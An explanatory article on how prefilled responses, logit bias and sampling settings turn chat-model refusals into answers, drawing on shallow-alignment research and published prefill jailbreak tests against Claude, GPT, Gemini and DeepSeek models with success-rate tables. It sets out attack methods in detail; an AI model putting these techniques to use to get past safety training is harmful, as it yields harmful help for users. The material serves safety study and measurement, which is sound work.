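# Prefilled responses, decoding controls and chat-model refusals

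## How a chat model comes to refuse, and what an interface lets the caller control

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer a person's typed requests in a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude both run on chat models. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help making a weapon.

Most people use a chat model through a website or phone app, where they can do little more than type messages. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some APIs let the caller, meaning whoever sends the request, write the first words of the answer, forbid certain words in it, or change how the software picks each word. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, and people who run one on their own machines have all of these controls.

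Software developers use prefilled responses and decoding controls for everyday jobs such as keeping an answer in a fixed format. These controls can also turn a refusal into an answer without changing the question, because of how a model generates a refusal.

### Tokens, logits and the chat template

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, in a loop called decoding. Microsoft's *Learn how to generate or manipulate text using the legacy completions API* gives the example of "As Descartes said, I think, therefore", which the model very probably continues with "I am".

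Conversation sits on top of this loop. Training usually starts with a huge body of ordinary text, which produces a "base" model that will continue anything. Developers then train that model further on text in the form of messages between a user and an assistant. "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens, though!", as the guide for programmers in Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open-weight models and maintains a widely used software library for running them.)

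A chat template turns a list of messages into that one sequence. It inserts control tokens that mark where each message starts and stops and who is speaking. Each model has its own template. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but use different markers, and each would perform far worse with the other's. Most templates also add a marker just before the answer to open the assistant's turn. If the programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

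### Refusal is part of the answer

A chat model generates a refusal one token at a time, as it does any other response. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) write that developers often train a model to give high probability to refusal tokens directly after a harmful request. An apology becomes the most likely opening, and after an apology, the rest of the refusal is the most likely continuation. This training does not add a separate check that inspects the request first and then allows or blocks an answer.

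Some providers do build such a checkpoint outside the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three ways a request can fail. A classifier, a separate model that watches the text as it streams out, can stop the answer and report a special stop reason. The API can reject the input with an error. Or the model can decline, in which case the caller receives ordinary text. Controlling the opening of an answer affects the refusals that the model writes but does not switch off a classifier that reads the result.

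*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines the internal states of small open-weight models to find the point where refusal fails. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state at the last token of a request to estimate whether the request is harmful. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, prefilling the answer with an affirmative opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The probe's average score was 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model now answered and 0.055 for harmless ones. The opening could not have affected these scores, because a model computes its state at the request before it processes any later text. The result does show that the model answered harmful requests even when its internal state carried a strong signal of harm.

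In a second experiment, Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefilled words, this time in a base model without safety training. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The prefill's effect therefore comes mostly from a language model's ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began, and does not depend on switching off a safety mechanism. Kwon did most of this work on models with under four billion parameters. Refusals also dropped in a heavily safety-trained model with 14 billion parameters, though 15% of them remained.

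### Who writes the transcript

Older APIs let the caller control the whole input text. In OpenAI's legacy completions interface, the input is a "freeform text string called a prompt", which the model continues. To hold a conversation this way, the caller types out the transcript, including the labels that show who is speaking. Anthropic once ran a similar interface, which expected one string with alternating labels for the human and the assistant. A caller could start the answer by typing after the assistant's label, because the format did not reserve the assistant's turn for the model.

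With a chat interface, the caller no longer assembles the transcript. As OpenAI explains to programmers switching to one, the caller sends a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant, and the provider's software applies the template. The provider can therefore choose what to accept in each place. For example, it can reject a list that ends with a half-written assistant message, which is hard to do when everything arrives as one string.

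OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from completions interfaces. OpenAI last updated its own in July 2023, and *Create completion* lists only three models for it, all old. Anthropic has deprecated its completions interface in favour of a message-based one. The change matters little for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model also applies the chat template and can edit it.

### The controls, by where they act

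**Prefill** acts on the text that the model continues. Normally the model's first token depends only on the request, its second on the request and the first token, and so on. With a prefill the caller fixes the first k tokens of the answer. The model starts writing at token k+1, which it draws from

P(next token | request, prefill).

An affirmative prefill takes the place of the opening words where the model would have apologised, which makes a refusal much less likely to follow. The caller does this without changing the model's parameters or the wording of the request. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, distinguishes short fixed prefills, such as an affirmative phrase, from deep prefills, which run to several sentences or include part of an answer.

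To prefill a response, the template must leave out the token that would end the assistant's message. It must also not add a marker for a new turn, because the model would then see a finished message followed by a new one. Raschka stresses this second point in *Why prompt templates matter*. Some models write out reasoning before the final answer, and the caller can prefill either part. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the final answer closes the reasoning stage before the model writes any reasoning, while prefilling the reasoning leaves that stage open for the model to continue.

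**Logit bias** acts on the scores. The caller adds a number b to the logit z of a chosen token, and the probability of token i becomes

p_i = exp((z_i + b_i)/T) / Σ_j exp((z_j + b_j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature. OpenAI accepts biases from −100 to 100. At T = 1 a bias of −100 multiplies a token's weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so in practice the token never appears. This is a ban, and the token a banned token. It holds for every position in the answer, whereas a prefill settles only the start.

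A ban applies only to specific tokens, so the model can still express the same word or meaning with others. OpenAI warns that a banned word can return with different capitalization or as a string of shorter tokens. In its example, a caller discourages "pot" in a sentence about making soup, and the model may write "saucepan" instead.

**Sampling settings** affect how each token is chosen. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear more often, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens.

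**Structured output** limits the model, at each step, to tokens that fit a format the caller supplies. In the method described for vLLM, an open-source program for running models, the software works out which tokens would still fit the format and masks the logits of the rest. OpenAI began offering structured output for JSON, a standard data format, with *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024).

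### What is and is not a prefill

In Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a prefill is text that the caller puts in an assistant message at the end of the message list. The model continues that message, and the response contains only the continuation.

Callers can also invent assistant messages earlier in the list, since Anthropic does not require these to come from Claude. Such a message can influence the answer, much as an example would, but unlike a prefill, it doesn't fix how the answer begins. The message is complete and a user message follows it, so the model starts a new turn and can still open with an apology.

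A user can also ask the model to start with certain words, but this is an instruction, which the model may or may not follow. In its advice on replacing prefills, Anthropic likewise tells developers that an instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) does not guarantee how the response starts, so their code should check. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also classifies a request for a particular opening as a change to the prompt, separate from changes to the system's configuration, such as its decoding scheme. When a provider stops accepting prefills, callers can still invent messages or request openings, and a success rate for any one of the three methods is little evidence of how well the other two work.

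### A worked example: the secret venue

Suppose a company has trained its party-planning bot to keep the venue of a surprise party secret, and a guest asks where the party is. For simplicity, assume the first token of the answer can only be "Sorry", with a logit of 6, or "The", with a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, the odds of "Sorry" over "The" are e⁶ to e², or about 55 to 1, so the bot opens with "Sorry" 98.2% of the time and with "The" 1.8% of the time.

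The model always declines after "Sorry". After "The", it names the venue in 70% of cases and still refuses in the other 30%, perhaps with "The venue is a surprise, so I can't tell you." The guest therefore learns the venue in 0.018 × 0.70, or about 1.3%, of answers.

The table shows what happens to that figure under each control. It keeps the 30% fixed, which is a simplification because a higher temperature or a ban would also affect later tokens.

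| What the caller does | Answer opens with "The" | Bot reveals the venue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Sets top-p to 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Raises the temperature to 2 | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Gives "Sorry" a bias of −4 | 50% | 35% |
| Bans "Sorry" | 100% | 70% |
| Prefills "The" | 100% | 70% |

These controls can also make a refusal more likely, as the top-p row shows. "Sorry" alone has more than 90% of the probability, so top-p drops "The" altogether.

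The ban and the prefill have the same effect only because the toy bot has two openings. A real model has many ways to start a refusal, and when a caller bans one, its probability spreads over all the remaining tokens, including those that start other refusals. I expect banning a single word to do much less in a real model than a prefill does.

Controlling the opening of an answer makes the leak more than fifty times as likely but does not guarantee it. The remaining 30% chance that the model does not leak depends on how well its training covered answers that have already started badly. If safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which researchers call "shallow alignment", that chance will be small.

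### What developers use the controls for

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* told developers that "a little prefilling goes a long way" and suggested it for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON or XML, and keeping a character consistent in role-play, where the prefill is the character's name in brackets. An older version, *Prefill Claude's response*, gives the example of a developer who wants to turn a product description into data. Prefilling a single opening brace makes the model skip the introduction and go straight to the product's name, size, price and colours.

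A caller can use a prefill and a token limit to restrict a response to a single letter. In Anthropic's current example, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about the Latin word for "ant". The caller ends the prefill just before the letter of the answer and caps the response at one token, so the model outputs only the letter C.

Developers also used prefills to resume an answer that had broken off partway and to add reminders to very long conversations. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists steering around unnecessary refusals as a use. A developer whose harmless question was refused could get past the refusal by writing the first words of the answer. The attack works the same way, and the two uses can't be distinguished from the prefill alone. Anthropic's models after the Claude 4.5 generation no longer accept prefills.

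### How researchers count successes

Most of the evidence on these controls is reported as an attack success rate. Researchers try to get a model to answer a set of harmful requests, and a judge (a person, a list of phrases or another model) decides which answers count as harmful help. The success rate is the share of requests for which the attempt worked. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate usually counts the goals achieved, not the attacks that succeeded. A request that gets harmful help only on the fiftieth attempt counts as one full success.

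The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was. In 31 of 50 final answers that the researchers read from one of the models, the model had merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

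No judge in the same study was always the strictest. A third judge, a fine-tuned classifier, scored the translation attack at 62.7% and an attack based on fiction at zero, while the scoring model put the fiction attack at 37.3%.

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate. The expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers that the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

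Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's labels give a failure rate of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. This is a concern for prefill and banned tokens, which tend to produce odd text that a judge may misclassify.

The request set should be treated with the same suspicion. Chouldechova and colleagues went through a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The original study had reported success rates of 31% to 52% on this set without any attack. Much of that success probably came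 from models answering questions they were free to answer.

The chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries. The party bot, asked the same plain question a hundred times, would have about a 72% chance of revealing the venue at least once. If a study reported only a success rate of roughly 70%, a reader could not tell whether it came from a single prefilled request or a hundred ordinary ones.

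Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, 100 times each. Every request had at least one success according to the phrase-matching judge, and half did according to the scoring model. The researchers' own informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a well-known comparison in which one method scored 89% and a rival scored 31%, but the first score used the best of 392 answers per request and the second used a single answer.

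Struppek and colleagues try 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each, so every request gets 115 attempts. They report the share of requests for which any attempt works, and the rate for the best single kind with its five variants. They then send each request 115 times without a prefill and compute both rates again to show how much repetition alone would achieve. An attempt counts as a success only if two separate judge models both rate the answer at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither judge is given the prefilled words, because it might otherwise count the caller's text against the model.

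## The finding that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They measured how far into an answer the effect of safety training extends and found that most of the effect is in the first few tokens.

Other researchers had noticed that further training changes the start of a model's text more than the rest, and one group had used the pattern to design attacks. Qi and colleagues credit this work, and their contribution was to connect the pattern to refusals and use it as a single explanation for several known attacks, including prefill.

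The researchers compared the base and safety-trained chat models from two open-weight families, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, at about seven billion parameters. Their test set, HEx-PHI, has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

### A refusal opening makes a base model look safe

Safety-trained models refuse with stock phrases. Llama's chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. Qi and colleagues tested how much these phrases matter by prefilling the base models' answers with them. The base models had no safety training. The table gives the share of answers that the judge rated harmful.

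| Prefilled opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest opening, the Gemma base model gave harmful answers less often than the safety-trained Gemma did with no prefill (2.1%). A base model learns from ordinary text, in which someone who apologises and says they can't help rarely goes on to help.

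Safety training could therefore succeed by raising the probability of a few opening words and leaving everything after them unchanged. The test shows that this shortcut would work, but not that developers' training works this way. To find that out, the researchers had to compare the base and chat models directly.

### Comparing the two models token by token

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the trained model gives token i the probability P(i) and the base model gives it Q(i), the divergence is

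D(P‖Q) = Σ_i P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

where the sum runs over every token that could come next. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It grows when the trained model gives a high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

Suppose that before training the party bot opened with "Sorry" 10% of the time and "The" 90% of the time. After training, the figures are 98.2% and 1.8%. The divergence at the first token is 0.982 × ln(0.982/0.10) + 0.018 × ln(0.018/0.90), or about 2.17. When both versions start from "The", the trained bot goes on to name the venue 70% of the time. If the untrained bot did so 75% of the time, the divergence at this step is only about 0.006. Nearly all of the training's effect is at the first token, and a caller who prefills "The" skips it.

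Qi and colleagues made the same comparison on harmful answers. They used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model and the chat model the request and the answer up to that point, then computed the divergence between the models' probabilities for the next token. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

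In the published version of the paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) add that a large KL divergence shows that two models differ, but not which one is safer. It can show where in a response safety training changed the model's predictions, but other tests are needed to establish what effect the change has.

One such test used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from Llama's chat model from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens. The researchers then repeated this kind of fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and constrained later tokens much less. The harmful rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Protecting the opening preserved most of the model's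 refusals, which is good evidence that the safety training had its effect there.

### Success as the prefill grows

The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) × P(rest | request, first token).

The probability that a chat model produces a particular harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first probability. If a caller prefills the first token, the outcome depends entirely on the second.

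Qi and colleagues prefilled chat models' responses with the opening tokens of harmful answers and let the models continue. Without a prefill, the rate of harmful answers was close to zero. For Llama's chat model, it rose to 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

The first five tokens account for most of the rise, and going from 20 to 40 adds less than one point. This flattening is expected if alignment is shallow, because a longer prefill makes little difference once the model is past the point where it would normally refuse. Even at 40 tokens, 43% of the answers did not get the top harm score. Some of these may have been late refusals and others weak answers, but the rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

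Without a prefill, the Llama base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. A prefill therefore raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers most of the way to the base model's. The comparison is rough, because a 40-token prefill already contains part of an answer and the base model had no prefill.

### Why training settles on the opening

Qi and colleagues offer a reason why each of the two usual stages of training mainly changes the first few tokens. In the first stage, the model imitates answers written by people, who don't naturally start to help with something harmful and then refuse. In the second, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. If the model already opens with a refusal nearly every time, there is almost no harmful text later in its answers for the scoring system to penalise.

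Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training updates a model. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each next token. In both refusals and harmful answers, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, which is high for open-ended text. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to correct in the later tokens and mostly corrects the opening.

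The paper also proves a version of this. If the model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient (which determines how far a training step moves the model) is at most C√(2ε) for the probabilities at that position, where C is a constant. At ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2C. At ε = 0.5, which is closer to what the paper measured, the limit is C, which would hold for any model. The proof supports the general idea but does not explain how strong the effect is in real models.

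*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the same imbalance. It points out that early tokens are part of the context for every later one, so errors at many positions help change how the model handles the start of a response.

Different training can spread the change beyond the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request and commits to a decision before it replies. Its divergence from an unaligned model is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 for a common training method and 9.0 for a method that trains in stages. The common method still had some effect deep in the answer, so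 "mainly the first few tokens" is more accurate than "only the first few tokens".

### The gap at the first token, in odds

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) examined the first token on its own. They took the highest logit among tokens that begin a refusal and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin an agreement. A positive gap means the leading refusal token is more likely than the leading agreement token.

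At a temperature of 1, a gap of Δ makes the refusal token e^Δ times as likely as the agreement token, just as the party bot's gap of 4 gave odds of about 55 to 1. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so gaps that look similar can produce very different odds.

Li and Liu computed the gap for 520 harmful requests in three small models, before and after training. The odds below follow from their median gaps.

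| Model | Median gap before | Odds before | Median gap after | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 45 to 1 for agreeing | +1.5 | 4.5 to 1 for refusing |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | 2.2 to 1 for refusing | +12.7 | 330,000 to 1 for refusing |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | 11 to 1 for refusing | +14.8 | 2.7 million to 1 for refusing |

Training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. When Li and Liu had the trained models always choose the most likely token, the first token was on their list of refusal tokens for 92.1% to 98.8% of the requests. Most of the exceptions were openings that take several tokens to become a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but".

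At odds of 330,000 to 1, sampling is very unlikely to produce a different first token. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the logit gap and cuts the odds to about 570 to 1, which is still a large margin. These odds don't protect against a prefill because the model doesn't choose the first token, so a model with a very wide gap can still be easy to prefill.

These results confirm that training has a large effect on the first token in newer and smaller models than those Qi and colleagues studied. They can't show that the effect fades later in the answer, because Li and Liu measured the gap only at the first position.

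### Why the harm signal doesn't stop the answer

Kwon found that the models that answer after a prefill still carry a strong internal signal that the request is harmful, and that the prefill comes too late to change it. Something must keep the signal from producing a refusal once the answer has begun.

The signal does have an effect when the prefill is weaker. Kwon tried a noncommittal opening on 70 harmful requests, and the model refused 41 and answered 29. When each refused request was compared with each answered one, the refused request had the higher harm score in 63% to 72% of pairs, depending on the layer of the model. Chance would give 50%. With a strong prefill, the model answered nearly every request, whatever its score. The sample is small, but it suggests that the signal is connected to refusal and that a strong prefill overrides it.

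Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found signs of a similar competition in a related attack that also gets a model to continue a text instead of replying to it. They studied attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. In Llama 2's chat model, amplifying three heads that supported refusal cut the attack's success rate from 16.0% to 4.4% on one set of requests. Amplifying three heads that supported continuation instead raised it to 64.2%. Answers were limited to 32 tokens, so these rates mostly reflect how answers begin.

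The two studies differ on how concentrated refusal is. Kwon switched off each attention head in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one at a time, and found that none was necessary for refusal. Deng and colleagues used larger models, a different attack and amplification, so the results don't strictly conflict. But they make it unsafe to assume that a few heads control refusal in every model.

The signal also persists as the answer goes on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if one inserts the marker for the start of an assistant's turn deep inside a harmful answer, the model's internal state at that marker clearly separates harmful from harmless text. This separation gets stronger as the answer gets longer, but it is much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens. The information is available, but the model doesn't normally use it to choose the next word.

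### Putting the signal back, position by position

Kwon then tested where the signal must act to restore refusal. Kwon first found the direction in the model's internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then prefilled the answer as before and added that direction at chosen positions across the prefill and the 18 tokens the model wrote after it. The main version used 100 harmful requests and the same 1.5-billion-parameter model.

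| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Opening token only | 9% |
| First half of the response | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole response | 41% |

The first half of the response recovered as much refusal as the whole, and in a further check the first third was enough. The second half had almost no effect, even at double strength.

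Changing a model's internal state can also restore refusals simply by disturbing the prefilled continuation. To check for this, Kwon added random directions of the same size. In a related run over the whole response, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals and the random directions restored 14% on average, although individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%. Disturbance alone therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the recovery.

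The "first half" includes the caller's prefill as well as roughly the first seven tokens that the model wrote. When Kwon added the signal only to the model's own tokens, refusals came back in at most 3% of cases. The experiment shows that this signal has to change how the model processes the caller's words, and that continuing it into the early answer makes it more effective. It does not show that the model's own first few words decide the outcome.

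A fuller intervention on the model's own tokens did restore refusals. Kwon took the model's average internal state during ordinary refusals, subtracted its average state during prefilled answers, and added the difference to the early part of new answers. This raised the refusal rate from about 0% to 74%. Adding the difference throughout the response gave 78%, while adding it only at the opening token gave 13%. Random changes of the same size restored no refusals. In a second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, the refusal rate was 69% when the difference was added to the early part and 4% when it was added only at the opening token.

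These results correct the "first few tokens" account in two places. Shallow alignment involves a stretch of early text, although a measurement such as the logit gap can suggest that a single token is decisive. After a prefill of several words, repairing one position does little, and the repair has to cover more of the early text. The account also describes where training changes the output, not how much information about the request the model represents. The harm signal is strong throughout, but the step from that signal to a refusal is confined to the start.

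Safety training does contribute to that step. When Kwon blocked early attention to the prefill, about eight times as much of the probability lost by the harmful continuation moved to refusal tokens in the safety-trained model as in its base model. But most of the prefill's effect came from the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, and the same blocking experiment gave a similar result in a base model with seven billion parameters. No one has repeated these experiments on models as large as those the leading companies sell.

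Reasoning models complicate the point about single tokens. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's small reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Both kinds of model had a similar internal refusal signal while processing harmful requests, but in the reasoning models it fell sharply at the first token they generated. Forcing a single safety-related word at that point cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the eight-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the seven-billion-parameter one. Longer safety phrases were often no better.

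A single token was enough here, most likely because nothing had yet committed the model to an answer. In Kwon's test, the affirmative words were already in the response and stayed there. The first token can strongly influence what follows, but changing the model's state at one token may not undo the effect of several affirmative words.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from shallow alignment to prefill runs as follows.

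1. Safety-trained models nearly always refuse with one of a few stock openings. This is measured, by Qi and colleagues in two models and by Li and Liu in three.
2. A refusal opening is enough to make even a base model refuse most of the time. This is measured in two base models.
3. On harmful answers, training changes the model's probabilities much more at the first few tokens than later. This is measured in two pairs of models from 2023 and 2024, with a statistic that has no direction.
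4. Past those tokens, a safety-trained model is about as likely as its base model to carry on with a harmful answer. This is inferred from premise 3.
5. A base model tends to carry on with a harmful answer that has already begun. This is measured, both in the next-token probabilities of Lyu and colleagues and in Kwon's base models.
6. A long enough prefill puts the model past those first tokens. This is true by construction, though how long is long enough varies between models.
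7. A prefill will therefore often get a harmful answer from a safety-trained model.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a small difference at each token can add up. Suppose a trained model has a 1% chance of turning to a refusal at every token, and its base model has a 0.01% chance. The divergence at each token is then only about 0.04, far below the 2.17 at the party bot's first token. But over 100 tokens, the trained model would turn to a refusal 63% of the time and the base model 1% of the time. A graph of the divergence could therefore make the safety training look shallow even if the model would stop most harmful answers partway, so finding out requires testing the model with an actual prefill.

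Qi and colleagues tested the conclusion directly and found success rates of 42% to 57% in Llama, so it doesn't depend on the fourth premise. The cause is still inferred. Their attempt to deepen the safety training reduced the success rate with a five-token prefill to 2.8%, but the training examples began with part of a harmful answer, so they also trained the model against this attack. The fine-tuning test with protected opening tokens is cleaner evidence about where safety training acts, although it concerns a different attack. Together with Kwon's experiments, it makes shallow alignment a well-supported explanation of why prefill works on models of this kind.

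This finding does not explain every attack, as Qi and colleagues say. Their co-author Prateek Mittal, quoted in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, calls deeper alignment necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also turn to a harmful answer after refusing at length, so a safe opening does not guarantee that the rest will be safe.

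## Tests of prefilling through commercial interfaces, 2024 to 2026

Qi and colleagues ran their models themselves, so they controlled all of the text. With a commercial model, a prefill has to pass through the provider's interface, and the provider may have safeguards that an outside tester can't see. Three tests under these conditions produced headline rates of 100%, more than 99%, and 15.7%.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested seven Claude models. Anthropic's interface did not provide the token probabilities the researchers used to attack other companies' models, but it accepted prefills at the time. Anthropic has since retired all seven models.

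In April 2025, Li, Hu and colleagues published tests of six models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*. They extended the work to fourteen models in an August revision.

In April 2026, Kien Do, a software developer at the security vendor Trend Micro, published a test of eleven models from four providers, although the results table lists only ten. Do ran the test with a scanner that Trend Micro sells, and recommends that scanner to readers.

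| Test | Requests | Judge | Tries | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4, full marks required | 1, 10 or 100 per request | A request with at least one harmful answer |
| Li and colleagues, April version | 520 from AdvBench | A language model | One fixed prefill, or repeated revision | A request with a harmful answer |
| Do | Malicious code and system-prompt leaks | Not described | 14 variants of the attack | Each harmful answer, counted separately |

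AdvBench is a public set of harmful requests from 2023.

### What the prefill adds

Andriushchenko and colleagues placed each request in a long prompt with rules about how to answer, and prefilled an affirmative opening that restated the task. They also tried each method alone, so their results show how much the prefill contributed. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The table gives the share of the 50 requests that succeeded.

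| Model | Prompt only, one try | Prompt and prefill, one try | Prompt and prefill, ten tries | Prefill only, one try | Prefill only, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 82% | 100% | 72% | 80% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 92% | 100% | 30% | 68% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 14% | 64% | 16% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 100% | 64% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 98% | 100% | 34% | 80% |
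| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 76% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 66% |

On the three Claude 3 models, the long prompt almost never worked until the researchers added the prefill. On Claude 2.0, the prompt alone did as well on a single try as the prompt with the prefill, so that model's 100% success rate is little evidence about the effect of prefilling. A prefill alone, tried once, succeeded on 16% to 72% of the requests, depending on the model.

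Ten tries got harmful help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 66% of the requests, compared with the 98.8% expected if every request had a 36% chance of succeeding on each try. The model evidently answered some requests easily after a prefill and repeatedly resisted others.

Claude 2.1 reached 100% only with 100 tries, and that figure is unreliable. The researchers read the answers and found that GPT-4, the judge, sometimes gave full marks to answers that only copied the prompt's outline and left the blanks unfilled. Each extra try gives the judge another chance to make this mistake.

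The effect of a prefill depends on both its content and its position in the assistant's message. Li and colleagues tested this with irrelevant prefills and, separately, with user messages that asked for an affirmative opening. Across the six models, irrelevant prefills succeeded on 1.2% to 7.9% of requests, and asking succeeded on 0.2% to 1.2%. On DeepSeek V3, an affirmative prefill succeeded on 57.1% of requests, compared with 0.6% for asking.

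A more elaborate prompt can still work without a prefill. Andriushchenko and colleagues used a long prompt that asks for a particular opening among many other instructions, and it succeeded on all 50 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same model complied with 1.2% of requests when Li and colleagues simply asked for an opening.

### Fixed and adapted prefills

An attacker can use a fixed prefill, which is the same general opening for every request, or an adapted prefill, which is specific to the request. In Li and colleagues' method, a second language model writes a prefill and uses the target model's answer to revise it. This repeats until a judge model classifies an answer as harmful or a set number of rounds is reached.

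The next table comes from the April version of the paper. Its last two columns cover ReNeLLM, an existing attack that rewords the request and places it in an invented scenario.

| Model | Fixed prefill | Adapted prefill | Disguised request, no prefill | Disguised request, fixed prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
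| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 87.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 74.4% |

Adapting the prefill raised the rate on every model, by as much as 49 points on Gemini 2.0 Pro. The adapted version gets more attempts, and its prefills can include persuasion and role-play. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages, so it doesn't show that better wording alone caused the gain.

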